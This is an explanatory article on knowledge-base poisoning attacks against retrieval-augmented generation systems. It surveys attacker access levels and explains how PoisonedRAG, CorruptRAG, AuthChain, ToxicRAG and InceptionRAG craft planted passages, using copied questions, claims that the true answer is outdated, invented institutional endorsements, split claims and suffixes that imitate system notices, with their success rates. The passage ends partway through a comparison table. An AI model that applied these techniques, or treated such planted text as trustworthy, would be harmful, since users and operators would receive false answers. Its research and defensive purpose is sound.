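# Poisoning the knowledge base of retrieval-augmented generation: write access, query-only attacks and compromised supply chains

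## What is a RAG knowledge base, and who can write to it?

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system looks up relevant texts before a language model answers a question. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) traces RAG to a research team at Facebook, now Meta, which introduced it in 2020. A language model's knowledge is limited to its training data, and the model tends to produce plausible falsehoods when that knowledge runs out. RAG was meant to ease both problems. A RAG system keeps a collection of texts outside the model, called its knowledge base or corpus. When a question arrives, the system fetches the few texts that look most relevant and passes them to the model with the question. Google's AI Overviews, Bing, Perplexity and many company chatbots work broadly this way. Their operators can update the system's knowledge by adding a document,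 without training a new model.

But anyone who can add a document can add a false one, and the model receives it as reference material like any other. Security researchers call this corpus poisoning or knowledge-base poisoning. A poisoned passage is a text that someone plants or alters to change the system's behaviour. The danger depends largely on who can write to the knowledge base, which is easier to see by following one document through the system.

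### From document to answer

A company's internal wiki might have a page saying that customers may return a product within 30 days. The system's ingestion software collects that page, along with any other sources the operator has chosen. *RAG Security and Privacy* (Arzanipour, Behnia and colleagues, 2025) lists Wikipedia, Reddit and other websites as public sources, and patient records and hospital staff's notes as private ones.

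The software then splits the page into passages, often called chunks. According to Mu and colleagues, a passage that is too long loses its central point, and one that is too short may break up the meaning. An embedding model turns each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. Before anyone asks a question, the embeddings go into the index, usually a vector database, with metadata and a link back to the original text.

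Now a customer asks how long she has to send the product back. The retriever, the component that picks out relevant texts, converts her question into an embedding too and compares it with those in the index. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, the work that introduced this kind of attack on RAG, write the score of each text as

$$S(Q, T_i) = Sim(f_Q(Q), f_T(T_i))$$

Here $Q$ is the question and $T_i$ is the $i$-th text in the knowledge base. The question encoder $f_Q$ and the text encoder $f_T$ are neural networks that produce the embeddings; some retrievers use the same network for both. $Sim$ measures how close two embeddings are. Common choices are the dot product, which multiplies the two embeddings number by number and adds up the results, and cosine similarity, which does the same after scaling both embeddings to length 1.

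The retriever keeps the $k$ texts with the highest scores, called the top-k. Zou and colleagues set $k$ to 5 by default. Some systems add a reranker, a slower but more precise model that reorders the candidates before the final selection. The system then combines the question, the top-k texts and the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt) into a single input, and the model answers "30 days."

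The score does not measure truth or authorship, so a passage enters the top-k if fewer than $k$ others score higher, wherever it came from. FAISS, a common library for searching embeddings, does not track who owns a document or who may write one, as *TriShieldRAG* (2026) points out, so the surrounding system has to supply those checks. *Security and Privacy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) stresses that a manipulated prompt affects one exchange, whereas poisoned evidence stays in the knowledge base until someone detects and removes it. Until then, it can reach every user whose question retrieves it.

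Most attack research concerns the early part of this path. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts 64 attack papers by where the attacker first intervenes. In 42 papers, the attacker plants content before retrieval. In 5 the attacker manipulates retrieval itself, and in 1 the attacker exploits the retrieved text afterwards. In the remaining 16, the attacker tries to extract private content rather than change the answers.

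### Six levels of access

The party that runs a RAG system does not usually write what is in it. In the set-up of *DenialRAG* (2026), the operator controls the retriever, the model and the system prompt, while the texts may come from editors, indexers, third parties and internal contributors. Access therefore comes in several levels, each with its own likely holder:

1. Sending queries only: any user of the chatbot. The attacker in *Highlight & Summarize* (2025) knows every document in the knowledge base and may ask anything, yet cannot change a word of what the system stores. (Agent memory, the stored records of past tasks that an AI agent retrieves as examples, complicates this, since a query can end up in it.)

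2. Publishing to a source that the system later ingests: a Wikipedia editor, a forum member, the owner of a website. *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (2026) gives the example of a web page that repeats the terms of a scientific question and adds misleading text. Its publisher touches neither the query nor the retriever, and still influences which evidence gets in. The publisher does have to wait for the system to collect the page, and it may never do so.

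3. Appending to the corpus: an employee with upload rights to a shared folder, or a customer of a service that accepts documents. *Towards Trustworthy Retrieval Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* (2025) treats this as the realistic case: the attacker can write but can neither read nor delete, like a user who uploads files to a database without seeing the rest of it.

4. Editing or deleting in the corpus: a knowledge-base administrator, or an employee with editorial rights over other people's pages.

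5. Writing to the index: a database administrator, or the company that hosts the vector database. This person can change stored embeddings and metadata directly, bypassing the steps that normally produce them.

6. Replacing the retriever: the supplier of the embedding model, or the engineer who installs it. The stored texts stay as they were, but the system finds different ones. Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieved But Not Reliable*, cite an attack named TrojanRAG, in which a compromised retriever fetches the attacker's texts whenever a query contains a trigger, a word or phrase that the attacker has chosen in advance.

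"Write access" means the ability to add, edit or delete the knowledge base's contents, including by writing to the index, however someone obtained that ability. Someone who publishes a page effectively gains write access once the system ingests it, without needing an account on the system.

This list is only a rough ranking. A supplier who can replace the retriever may be unable to add a single text, and a wiki editor may not know which systems use the wiki. Attackers can also combine powers. In *PIDP-Attack* (2026), the attacker plants passages in the corpus and also alters other people's queries on their way to the system, for instance through a compromised plugin or proxy server, to steer retrieval towards the planted passages. An ordinary user can send only their own queries, so altering someone else's requires additional access.

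Published attacks mostly assume that the attacker can only add text. Zou and colleagues and Arzanipour and colleagues both define the poisoned knowledge base as $\mathcal{D} \cup \Gamma$, where $\mathcal{D}$ is the original texts and $\Gamma$ the malicious ones. *ToxicRAG* (2026) and *InceptionRAG* (2026) explicitly rule out modifying or deleting existing documents. The true page about the 30 days therefore remains in the knowledge base and competes for a place in the top-k, whereas someone with editing rights could change the number. On a wiki itself, an editor can remove the true sentence as well as insert a false one, but the formula covers only the insertion. Results for attackers who can only add text therefore probably understate what an administrator's stolen account would allow.

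### What the attacker can do, and what the attacker knows

Security papers call an attacker white-box if they know a component's internal parameters and black-box if they do not. Either kind of attacker may or may not have write access. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, therefore treats knowledge and capabilities separately in its taxonomy of attacks on AI. Knowledge ranges from black-box through grey-box to white-box. For generative systems, the capabilities are control of training data, access to queries, control of resources and control of the model. Control of resources matters most here, because it lets an attacker modify the documents or web pages that a model will take in while it runs.

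The literature on RAG separates an attacker's knowledge from their capabilities less clearly. Tran and colleagues list "insert-only" access to the corpus under the attacker's knowledge, although inserting is a capability. They also let a white-box attacker fine-tune or modify the model, which is far more than knowing its parameters. *TriShieldRAG* classifies black-box and white-box access as capabilities, and gives its black-box attacker write access. Arzanipour and colleagues classify attackers by access to the model and knowledge of the data. This scheme omits write access, even though their own definition of poisoning requires someone to insert documents. They add that white-box attackers represent insiders. Some insiders fit that description, but a clerk who can upload a policy document is also an insider, and very likely knows nothing about the retriever's parameters.

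Even between papers that use "black-box" for knowledge alone, its meaning shifts. Tran and colleagues allow a black-box attacker to query the retriever and look at the ranked results. Zou and colleagues forbid this. In their work, moreover, both labels refer to the retriever only, and in both settings the attacker can neither inspect nor query the language model. A side-by-side view shows how much the labels leave out:

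| Attacker in | Can do | Knows |
|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues, black-box setting | Add a few passages per target question | The target questions; nothing about the inside of the retriever or the model |
| Zou and colleagues, white-box setting | The same | Also the retriever's parameters |
| *InceptionRAG* | Add a few documents; query the system and read its answers | The target questions; no parameters or embedding weights |
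| *ToxicRAG* | Append one document per target question | The target questions; not which embedding model the system uses |
| *Highlight & Summarize* | Send queries only | Every document in the knowledge base |

*Glue pizza and eat rocks* (2024) mixes the categories in another way. Its attacker plants content through wikis and forums and has the retriever's parameters, but doesn't know the language model's parameters or what users will ask. The paper calls this "gray-box". "White-box retriever, black-box model" would be clearer, because access labels should always name the component they describe.

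Attackers can often gain white-box knowledge of a retriever by downloading it for free. Zou and colleagues give the example of ChatRTX, a RAG application from NVIDIA whose default retriever is publicly available on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Anyone can study that retriever in full, but this doesn't give them write access to anyone's knowledge base. Conversely, *ToxicRAG* describes its attacker as black-box towards the target system's components but "not as knowledge-free", since the attacker knows in advance which questions to target.

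### Training-data poisoning and prompt injection

Two better-known attacks resemble knowledge-base poisoning. In training-data poisoning, as NIST defines it, the attacker inserts or modifies samples in the data from which a model learns. Training carries the effect into the model's parameters, so deleting the bad sample afterwards does not undo it. Knowledge-base poisoning leaves the parameters unchanged. A poisoned passage takes effect when the system indexes it and stops working once the operator removes it from the corpus and the index. Zou and colleagues also note that poisoning the training of a model or retriever from a company such as Meta or Google can be hard, whereas their own attack poisons the documents in the knowledge base instead.

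Poisoning training data and poisoning a knowledge base can overlap. A retriever is a trained model, so someone who poisons its training data attacks the RAG system through the retriever's parameters. A single web page can also be used for both kinds of poisoning, if a model developer scrapes it for training and a RAG operator ingests it for retrieval.

Prompt injection plants instructions. It works because a language model receives instructions and data through the same channel and may treat a command inside a document as if it came from the operator. NIST distinguishes direct injection, where the attacker is the user typing the prompt, from indirect injection, where a third party hides the instruction in material that the system will read. A poisoned passage in the narrow sense contains a false claim, such as a return period of 10 days, rather than an instruction, and the attack depends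 on the model treating its sources as accurate.

Indirect injection overlaps with poisoning because it needs the same control of resources, and an attacker can put an instruction into a knowledge base as easily as a falsehood. Tran and colleagues write that an injected document can serve as misleading evidence, as context that comes up only with a trigger, or as a carrier of instructions. Poisoning refers to where the text sits and injection to what it does once the model reads it, so an instruction planted in a corpus is both.

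Zou and colleagues compared planted claims with planted instructions, using PaLM 2, a Google model from 2023. On Natural Questions, a set of questions answerable from Wikipedia, planted claims produced the attacker's answer for 97% of the target questions and planted instructions for 62%. Part of that gap arose because the retriever found the instructions less often. On HotpotQA, where it found nearly all passages of both kinds, the figures were 99% and 93%. In practice, the two may differ more in how easily they are detected. A filter that looks for commands would miss a plain false statement, so Xu and colleagues warn that detecting prompt injection does not by itself prevent corpus poisoning.

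### How researchers measure an attack

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of targeted queries for which the system gives the attacker's chosen output. For $M$ target questions $Q_1, \dots, Q_M$ with chosen answers $R_1, \dots, R_M$, Zou and colleagues write the quantity that the attacker tries to maximise as

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}\big[LLM(Q_i; \mathcal{E}(Q_i; \mathcal{D} \cup \Gamma)) = R_i\big]$$

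where $\mathcal{E}(Q_i; \mathcal{D} \cup \Gamma)$ is the set of top-k texts from the poisoned knowledge base, and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

Zou and colleagues count an attack as successful if the attacker's chosen answer appears anywhere in the model's response. This favours the attacker, because a response that mentions the false answer in order to reject it would also count. When they checked by hand, they found similar rates overall, though the rate for GPT-4 in the black-box setting on Natural Questions fell from 97% to 92%. Attack success rate (ASR) also differs from lost accuracy. Without any attack, their default system answered only 70% of those target questions correctly, so some successful attacks replaced one wrong answer with another.

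Other definitions of success are much weaker. Arzanipour and colleagues count poisoning as successful if at least one poisoned document is retrieved for the targeted query. *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval* likewise measures retrieval, not the final answer. The definition can determine whether an attack counts as a success. As a baseline, Zou and colleagues planted passages containing only the target question. The retriever found all of them, which is complete success under Arzanipour and colleagues' definition, but the ASR on Natural Questions was 3%.

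Zou and colleagues measure retrieval separately, using precision (the share of the top-k retrieved texts that is malicious) and recall (the share of the malicious passages that the retriever finds). Their attacker plants five passages per question and the system retrieves five texts, so precision and recall are equal.

The poisoning rate is the share of the whole knowledge base that the attacker has planted, or $|\Gamma| / |\mathcal{D} \cup \Gamma|$. Zou and colleagues' Natural Questions corpus holds 2,681,468 clean texts, so five planted passages make up about 0.00019% of the total, or fewer than two in a million. The rate grows with the number of targeted questions. At five passages each, ten questions need 50 passages, or about 19 in a million. But the model receives only the five texts that the retriever returns for a question, and if all five are planted, all the retrieved text comes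 from the attacker.

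## How does a planted passage change the answer?

Planted text that fills the top-k produces a false answer only if it also contains the false claim in a form that the model will repeat. Researchers first worked out how to get planted text retrieved, and later how to write the claim.

### The 2023 forerunner

Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, attacked search rather than question answering. Their attacker adds a few passages to a corpus and wants the retriever to return at least one of them for as many questions as possible, including questions the attacker has never seen. Starting from an ordinary passage and a set of sample questions, the attacker looks for the text $p$ with the highest average similarity to those questions:

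$$\max_{p} \; \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} f_Q(q_j) \cdot f_T(p)$$

Here $q_1, \dots, q_n$ are the sample questions, $f_Q$ and $f_T$ are again the retriever's two encoders, and similarity is the dot product. Zhong and colleagues approximated the maximum with HotFlip, which uses the retriever's gradients (how the score responds to small changes in the input) to estimate which replacement for a given token (a word or part of one) would raise the score most. They ran 5,000 rounds of replacements on each 50-token passage. To cover many topics, they grouped similar questions and built one passage per group.

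Contriever is a retriever trained without labelled pairs of questions and passages. A single planted passage reached its top 20 results for 84.2% of unseen questions from Natural Questions, and with 50 planted passages, at least one did so for 99.4%. DPR, which is trained on labelled pairs, was much more resistant, with rates of 0% for one passage and 18.8% for 50. With 500 passages, though, every retriever in the main comparison returned a planted passage in the top 20 for at least half the questions. The passages also worked in corpora they were not built for. Those made for Contriever with Natural Questions reached the top 20 for 94.1% of questions in a financial dataset.

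The attack needs white-box access to the retriever. Passages built for Contriever succeeded less than 0.5% of the time against a further-trained version of the same retriever, and never against other retriever families or BM25, a method that matches keywords. The attack also needs many questions. *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval* (2025) notes that Zhong and colleagues assume access to a complete training set of them.

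The resulting text is mostly gibberish. Zhong and colleagues also tried starting each passage with a fixed conspiracy-theory sentence, which cut the success rate on Contriever to 11.7% with one passage and 59.6% with ten. Someone reading the search results would see that sentence, but it would be unrelated to their question, and the experiment did not use a language model. When Zou and colleagues later put gibberish passages of this kind into a RAG system, the retriever returned 99% of them on Natural Questions, but the model gave the attacker's answer 1% of the time.

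### From one goal to two conditions

PoisonedRAG, whose peer-reviewed version Zou and colleagues presented at the USENIX Security Symposium in August 2025, targets particular questions. The attacker picks $M$ questions and a false answer for each, then adds $N$ passages per question to the knowledge base. The attacker cannot read the existing texts or access the language model. In the black-box setting, the attacker has only write access and knowledge of the questions; in the white-box setting, the attacker also has the retriever's parameters.

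Zou and colleagues write the attacker's task as an optimisation problem, whose objective is the ASR formula given earlier:

$$\max_{\Gamma} \; \text{ASR}(\Gamma) \quad \text{subject to the model reading only } \mathcal{E}(Q_i; \mathcal{D} \cup \Gamma) \text{ for each } Q_i$$

Under this constraint, the retriever selects the top-k texts from the original and planted texts combined, so the attacker does not choose which texts the model receives.

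The attacker cannot solve this problem directly, because the original texts $\mathcal{D}$ are hidden, as are the parameters of a closed model such as GPT-4. Even with the parameters, computing gradients through a model that has billions of them and generates its answer one token at a time would take a lot of computation, and the result might not work on another model. Zou and colleagues therefore replace the problem with two simpler requirements on each passage $P$, written for a question $Q$ and a target answer $R$.

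The *retrieval condition* comes from the constraint. The passage must be among the top-k for its question:

$$P \in \mathcal{E}(Q; \mathcal{D} \cup \Gamma)$$

If the retriever leaves it out, it cannot affect the answer. The *generation condition* comes from the objective. The model should give the target answer when the passage is the only text it receives:

$$LLM(Q; P) = R$$

Zou and colleagues call both conditions necessary, but strictly this is true only of retrieval. At least one planted passage has to be retrieved, unless the model would have given the false answer anyway. The attacker cannot test how the model will answer when the passage appears beside texts the attacker has never seen. The generation condition therefore requires the passage to work alone, on the assumption that this makes it more likely to work alongside other texts. A passage that works alone could still fail next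 to the true page, and several passages that each fail alone might succeed together.

### One passage in two parts

The two conditions can conflict. The text most similar to a question is the question itself, which asserts nothing, while a good false statement may share few words with the question. Zou and colleagues get round this by building the passage from two pieces:

$$P = S \oplus I$$

where $\oplus$ means joining two texts end to end. $I$ carries the false claim and serves the generation condition. $S$ is there for the retriever.

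The attacker first makes $I$ by having a language model write a short statement, about 30 words by default, that supports the target answer. The attacker then checks whether a model given only that statement answers the question as intended and, if not, tries again, up to 50 times. This took an average of 1.2 to 2.7 queries per passage, depending on the dataset. The model that writes $I$ can be different from the one under attack. Zou and colleagues used GPT-4 by default, but even statements written by LLaMA-2-7B, a small open model from Meta, reached 92% ASR on Natural Questions and 79% on MS-MARCO, a dataset built from web documents.

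For $S$, the black-box attacker simply uses the target question, so that $S = Q$. Nothing resembles the question more closely, and repeating it leaves the meaning of $I$ alone. The white-box attacker can search for something better:

$$S = \arg\max_{S'} Sim(f_Q(Q), f_T(S' \oplus I))$$

Zou and colleagues apply Zhong and colleagues' search to one known question, keeping the false statement fixed. They start from the question and use HotFlip to replace words, which takes about 26 seconds per passage, compared with roughly a millionth of a second for copying the question. A method that allows only synonyms leaves more natural text but takes more than a minute and lowers the attack success rate on Natural Questions from 97% to 93%.

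### Testing the attack

Zou and colleagues used three question-answering datasets, each with its own knowledge base. Natural Questions has about 2.7 million texts and HotpotQA has 5,233,329, both from Wikipedia. MS-MARCO has 8,841,823, collected through Microsoft's Bing search engine. From each dataset they drew 100 questions with short factual answers, in ten batches of ten. They had GPT-4 invent a wrong answer to each question and checked these answers by hand. By default, they set $N = 5$ and $k = 5$ and used Contriever as the retriever and PaLM 2 as the model. They also tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, two sizes of LLaMA-2 and three of Vicuna, an open chat model. Newer models have superseded all eight.

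Without an attack, the default system answered 70% of the target questions correctly on Natural Questions, 80% on HotpotQA and 83% on MS-MARCO. With five planted passages per question and a black-box retriever, it gave the attacker's answer to 97%, 99% and 91% of them. On the other models, the black-box attack succeeded on between 88% and 98% of the questions.

The comparison with simpler attacks is more informative than the headline figures. In each cell below, the first number is the attack success rate (ASR) with PaLM 2, and the second is the share of planted passages that the retriever returned.

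| What the attacker plants | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 3% / 100% | 6% / 100% | 2% / 100% |
| Zhong and colleagues' gibberish | 1% / 99% | 1% / 100% | 3% / 97% |
| A string optimised to force the answer | 2% / 0% | 1% / 0% | 2% / 0% |
| The false statement alone ($I$) | 69% / 48% | 100% / 99% | 57% / 36% |
| PoisonedRAG, black-box retriever | 97% / 96% | 99% / 100% | 91% / 89% |
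| PoisonedRAG, white-box retriever | 97% / 100% | 94% / 100% | 90% / 94% |

The top two rows isolate the generation condition. The retriever returned nearly all of the planted passages in these rows, so they took up almost the whole context, but the attack still failed because they contained no claim about the answer. These rows also show roughly how often the target answer appears by chance.

The optimised string comes from GCG, a method that searches for character sequences that make a model start its reply in a chosen way. Zou and colleagues attribute its failure to retrieval, and the retriever did return none of these strings. But they had optimised the strings on Vicuna-7B, not PaLM 2, so the strings might have failed even if the retriever had returned them.

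Testing the false statement on its own gives better evidence for the retrieval condition. On Natural Questions, the retriever returned 48% of these statements, an average of between two and three of the five per question. Putting the question in front of each statement doubled that share and raised the attack success rate from 69% to 97%. On MS-MARCO, the same change raised the success rate from 57% to 91%.

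On HotpotQA, the plain false statement reached 100%, one point above the full attack. The retrieval condition still held there, because the retriever returned 99% of those statements without any help. An attacker who writes a clear false paragraph on the right subject may therefore need no technique, depending on how closely an ordinary answer resembles the question and on what else the corpus contains.

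### How much does knowing the retriever help?

The white-box and black-box attacks perform about equally well in these tests. Across the 24 combinations of dataset and model, the average attack success rate (ASR) is 94% in both settings. Zou and colleagues write that the white-box attack does better "in most cases", but in their results it is ahead in 11 combinations, behind in 10 and level in 3. The white-box attack also has the lowest ASR, 74% for LLaMA-2-13B on MS-MARCO, where the black-box attack reaches 91%.

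White-box access raised the share of planted passages that the retriever returned from 96% to 100% on Natural Questions and from 89% to 94% on MS-MARCO. There was little room for improvement, though. Zou and colleagues suspect that the optimisation also had a drawback, because replacing words can disturb the meaning. They also suggest that a plain copy of the question helps the model connect the claim to what the user asked.

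A result in Zou and colleagues' appendix fits the idea that altering a planted passage's wording can make it less likely to change the answer. They tested the false statement ($I$) alone in a white-box version, apparently by altering its words. On HotpotQA, the retriever returned 99% of the statements with or without the alterations, but the attack success rate (ASR) fell from 100% to 71% with them.

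Copying the question into the planted passage worked on all three retrievers that Zou and colleagues tried, with attack success rates between 95% and 97% on Natural Questions. Zhong and colleagues' passages, by contrast, worked only against the retriever they were built for. Any competent retriever has to place a question close to a text that begins with that same question, so an attacker who knows the question doesn't need the retriever's parameters. Zhong and colleagues' attacker targeted questions nobody had asked yet.

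Knowing the retriever helped in some cases. With a version of Contriever trained further on MS-MARCO, the white-box attack reached 93% on that dataset and the black-box attack 83%. When Zou and colleagues had GPT-4 rephrase the target questions as a defence, the black-box rate on Natural Questions fell from 97% to 87%, while the white-box rate fell only to 93%. On HotpotQA, the black-box attack still did better after rephrasing, at 93% compared with 86%.

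### A worked example

Suppose the company wiki holds 20,000 passages, and its returns page gives customers 30 days to return an item. An attacker with upload rights who wants the chatbot to answer "10 days" adds five passages, each made of the expected question and a false statement about the policy.

A customer asks the question. Say the true page has a similarity score of 0.74 and the next four genuine passages score between 0.61 and 0.69, while the planted ones score between 0.82 and 0.88. (These scores are invented.) With $k = 5$, all five places go to the attacker and the true page comes sixth. The poisoning rate is

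$$\frac{5}{20{,}000 + 5} \approx 0.025\%$$

and the share of planted text in what the model reads is 100%.

Now put the same number of passages into a far bigger corpus. Zou and colleagues built a chatbot on a full copy of English Wikipedia from December 2018, cut into 21,015,324 texts of 100 words. Five passages there make up about 0.000024%, roughly a thousandth of the rate in the company wiki. Yet the black-box attack still reached 95%, 100% and 94% on the three sets of questions. A larger corpus could contain more genuine texts that outscore the planted ones, but here it hardly did: on the Natural Questions set, the retriever returned 95% of the planted passages, compared with 96% in the smaller corpus. The poisoning rate therefore says little about the danger to a targeted question. The share of the top-k matters much more, and if planted passages always outrank genuine ones, that share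 is

$$\frac{\min(N, k)}{k}$$

Had the attacker in the example added only two passages, the model would have read both of them, the true page and two other genuine passages, so the planted share would have been 40%. Zou and colleagues measured what happens at each such share by fixing how many of the five retrieved texts were planted. These are the black-box results:

| Planted texts among the five | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
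|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 48% | 76% | 84% | 90% | 100% |
| HotpotQA | 54% | 64% | 78% | 88% | 100% |
| MS-MARCO | 44% | 65% | 84% | 93% | 99% |

An attacker can change the answer without planting a majority of the texts. One planted text out of five did so about half the time, and two did so for 64% to 76% of questions. The first column also shows that the generation condition doesn't guarantee success, because roughly half of the passages designed to work alone failed alongside other texts.

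A minority of planted texts may sometimes win because the genuine texts don't contain the answer. The system got 30% of the Natural Questions targets wrong before any attack, so for some questions the other four texts probably offered no correct answer to compete with the planted passage. Zou and colleagues do not separate those questions from the ones where a true answer was present. A company's returns page would normally be among the retrieved texts, so changing the answer with a lone passage would be harder in that example than these averages suggest.

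### Changing k and the number of added passages

The formula for the planted share also accounts for most of the results when Zou and colleagues varied $k$ and the number of planted passages separately. With $k$ held at 5, ASR rose as the attacker added up to five passages, then levelled off because only five passages are retrieved.

With $N$ held at 5, ASR stayed high as long as the system retrieved five texts or fewer. Above that, genuine texts filled the extra places and ASR fell slowly, although the retriever still found almost all the planted passages. At $k = 50$, when planted passages made up about a tenth of the retrieved texts, the black-box attack still succeeded for 41% of the HotpotQA questions. Planting more passages raised the rate again. Retrieving more text also increases the operator's cost for every query, whereas the attacker only has to plant the passages once.

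Changing the length of the false statement had almost no effect. Putting $S$ after $I$ instead of before it also made little difference, giving 96% on Natural Questions.

### More elaborate systems, and the questions nobody targeted

Some RAG systems check retrieved text before they use it. Zou and colleagues tested Self-RAG, which trains the model to decide when retrieved text is useful and to criticise its own drafts, and CRAG, which grades retrieved texts with a separate component. The black-box attack had a success rate of 73% to 87% on Self-RAG and 74% to 78% on CRAG. Both designs check mainly for relevance, and a passage that opens with the user's own question is highly relevant.

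An agent that searched step by step was harder to fool, with attack success rates of 72% on Natural Questions, 58% on HotpotQA and 52% on MS-MARCO. Zou and colleagues do not explain the drop. One likely cause is that the agent writes its own search phrases, which no longer match the copied question.

Questions that the attacker did not target were almost unaffected. In the black-box setting, the retriever returned a planted passage for 0.3% of 1,000 such questions from Natural Questions, and none of the answers changed. In the white-box setting, it returned one for 0.9% of the questions, and 0.4% of the 1,000 answers changed. An operator who checks quality with a random sample of questions would therefore find the attack hard to notice.

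### Why the attack sometimes fails

Zou and colleagues trace the attack's failures to two causes. Sometimes a genuine text with the right answer is among the top-k retrieved texts. In other cases, all five retrieved texts are planted, but the model still answers correctly because the false statement also mentions the true answer. For instance, a statement that something has a new name may also give the old one, which the model can identify as correct from its training data.

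Some of GPT-4's statements had a related weakness because they set the false claim in an alternate universe. The model would report the claim as true there and give the correct answer for the real world. Zou and colleagues' automatic scoring counts such answers as successful attacks, but checking by hand lowered the average success rate over five models by only two to three points.

Later work defines a successful attack more strictly. *Architecture Matters* (2026) counts an attack as successful only if the response contains the false answer and does not produce the correct one. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, use a language model to judge whether a response endorses the false answer or merely mentions it, and find that the choice of criterion can change which defence performs best.

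A more practical objection is that the experiment placed each passage in the knowledge base whole. *Confundo* (2026) points out that real systems split documents into chunks before indexing them, and that earlier attacks work only when the document is short enough not to be split. In a longer document, a chunk boundary could fall between $S$ and $I$, so that the retriever finds one chunk while the claim is in another. *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning* (2026) adds that overlapping chunks can instead help the attack, because they may put the same poisoned content into the index several times.

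Newer models mostly affect the generation condition, since the retriever returns the same passages whichever model reads them. In *DenialRAG*'s tests with one planted passage per question, PoisonedRAG's average success rate was 54.7% on cheaper models and 42.8% on frontier models. *Poisoned Playbooks* (2026) planted false write-ups in the knowledge base of AI agents that solve security challenges. When an attack failed, the agent had often retrieved the false claim and rejected it.

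## How few documents are enough, and do the attacks work on current models?

Zou and colleagues' success rates of over 90% come from an easy case, in which five planted passages can fill all five places in the context, leaving nothing there to contradict them. With only one planted passage among the five, their attack worked about half the time.

*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measured how much correct evidence an unpoisoned system normally retrieves. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, judged the five texts retrieved for each of 50 queries from Natural Questions. Only a few queries had four texts that supported the right answer, and most had fewer than three. Five planted passages are therefore more than an attacker needs to outnumber the correct texts. An attacker who can add only one passage will often face one or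 two correct texts, plus several that are on the subject but don't answer the question. Planting a single passage is realistic for someone who gets one chance to edit a wiki, and one odd passage is less conspicuous than five.

### How one passage outweighs the correct ones

A lone poisoned passage has to give the model some reason to disregard the texts that contradict it. Zhang and colleagues' CorruptRAG attack does this by discrediting the correct answer in advance. The passage opens with a copy of the question, as in PoisonedRAG, then describes the correct answer as outdated and presents the false answer as the latest information. In the returns example, the passage would state that the model may come across documents giving 30 days and that those documents are old, so the genuine page would fit that description when the model reads it.

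The attacker has to know the correct answer. Zhang and colleagues suggest asking the system for it beforehand, which seems inconsistent with their assumption that the attacker cannot query the system's language model.

One version of CorruptRAG uses a fixed template. In the other, a language model rewrites the template as a short, factual-sounding paragraph, retrying up to five times if a test model doesn't give the false answer. The rewriting should help the attack work on related questions. A template claiming that this is the 19th century may change the answer to "What century do we live in?" but not to "Is this the 19th century?"

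With GPT-4o-mini on Natural Questions, the template succeeded on 97% of questions, compared with 69% for a single PoisonedRAG passage. Both open with the same copied question, and the retriever returned them about equally often (98% and 99%), so the improvement came from how the model handled the text after retrieval.

Zhang and colleagues also tried planting an instruction instead of a claim. With one passage per question, instructions beat PoisonedRAG's black-box claims in all 12 combinations of dataset and model. Zou and colleagues had found the opposite with five passages, probably because a single passage has to override the other texts, while five agreeing claims leave little to override. But instructions are easier to detect. A language model used as a detector cut their success rate on Natural Questions to 6% but left CorruptRAG's above 90%.

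AuthChain, the attack in *One Shot Dominance* (2025), targets questions that need several linked facts, such as who directed the film that won a certain prize in a certain year. The attacker has a language model extract what the question asks for, the people or things it mentions, and how they are related. A second step produces a passage that covers the whole chain. One model checks the passage for missing links and another fills them in, which took 1.3 rounds on average. Genuine texts may each supply only one link, so a passage with all of them has an advantage in the ranking and when the model reads it. The attacker then adds an endorsement from a suitable institution and a recent date.

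False documents are much more effective when they claim an authority's endorsement. *One Shot Dominance* tested this on 118 HotpotQA questions that GPT-3.5 could answer correctly without retrieval. It changed the answer in genuine documents, then compared these plain forgeries with versions that claimed the backing of an invented institution. When half of the documents were correct, GPT-4o gave the false answer 17.9% of the time with plain forgeries and 55.5% of the time with endorsed ones. When three quarters were correct, plain forgeries almost never worked (2.5%), but endorsed ones still succeeded 46.1% of the time.

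The linked-evidence format also made correct documents more effective. When half of the documents were poisoned, rewriting the correct ones in that format raised average accuracy from 79.6% to 88.1%.

ToxicRAG, from September 2026, combines CorruptRAG's treatment of the old answer with AuthChain's appeal to authority. In the poisoned passage, the attacker concedes that the correct answer used to be right, invents events that supposedly changed it, and attributes the new answer to a list of institutions. By default, the passage names 15 institutions in at most 220 words. The attacker tests it on a model that is given only the passage and the question, and revises it up to twice.

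### Splitting the false claim between two passages

InceptionRAG, also from September 2026, needs two passages per question and aims to avoid stating the false answer anywhere in the corpus. For the returns policy, one passage might say that customers have 10 days to exchange an item, and the other that exchanges and returns have the same time limit. A model that reads both can infer a 10-day return period, but a filter that examines documents one at a time has less to find because neither passage states that period.

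The attacker then adds a suffix to each passage to make the model trust it over genuine texts. These suffixes imitate system notices or tell the model how to reason, so the attack is partly a prompt injection. If the standard suffixes fail on a question, the attacker tries close variants, using up to 25 queries to the target system. During these trials, the attacker can paste the two passages into the query, and so needs to write only the final version to the corpus.

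Much of the attack's success comes from that trial and error. In *InceptionRAG*'s main tests, the full attack succeeded on 80% to 90% of questions. The two passages succeeded on 28% to 66% without suffixes, and on 22% to 65% with standard suffixes that were not adjusted for individual questions. On MS-MARCO with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, adding the standard suffixes lowered the success rate from 40% to 22%. The 80% to 90% rate therefore applies to an attacker who can test and adjust the attack on the target system, an ability that CorruptRAG, AuthChain and ToxicRAG do not use.

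### Why the success rates are not comparable

The published results look similar at first. These are the ranges across the models in each paper's main tests:

| Attack | Passages planted / texts retrieved | Models | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
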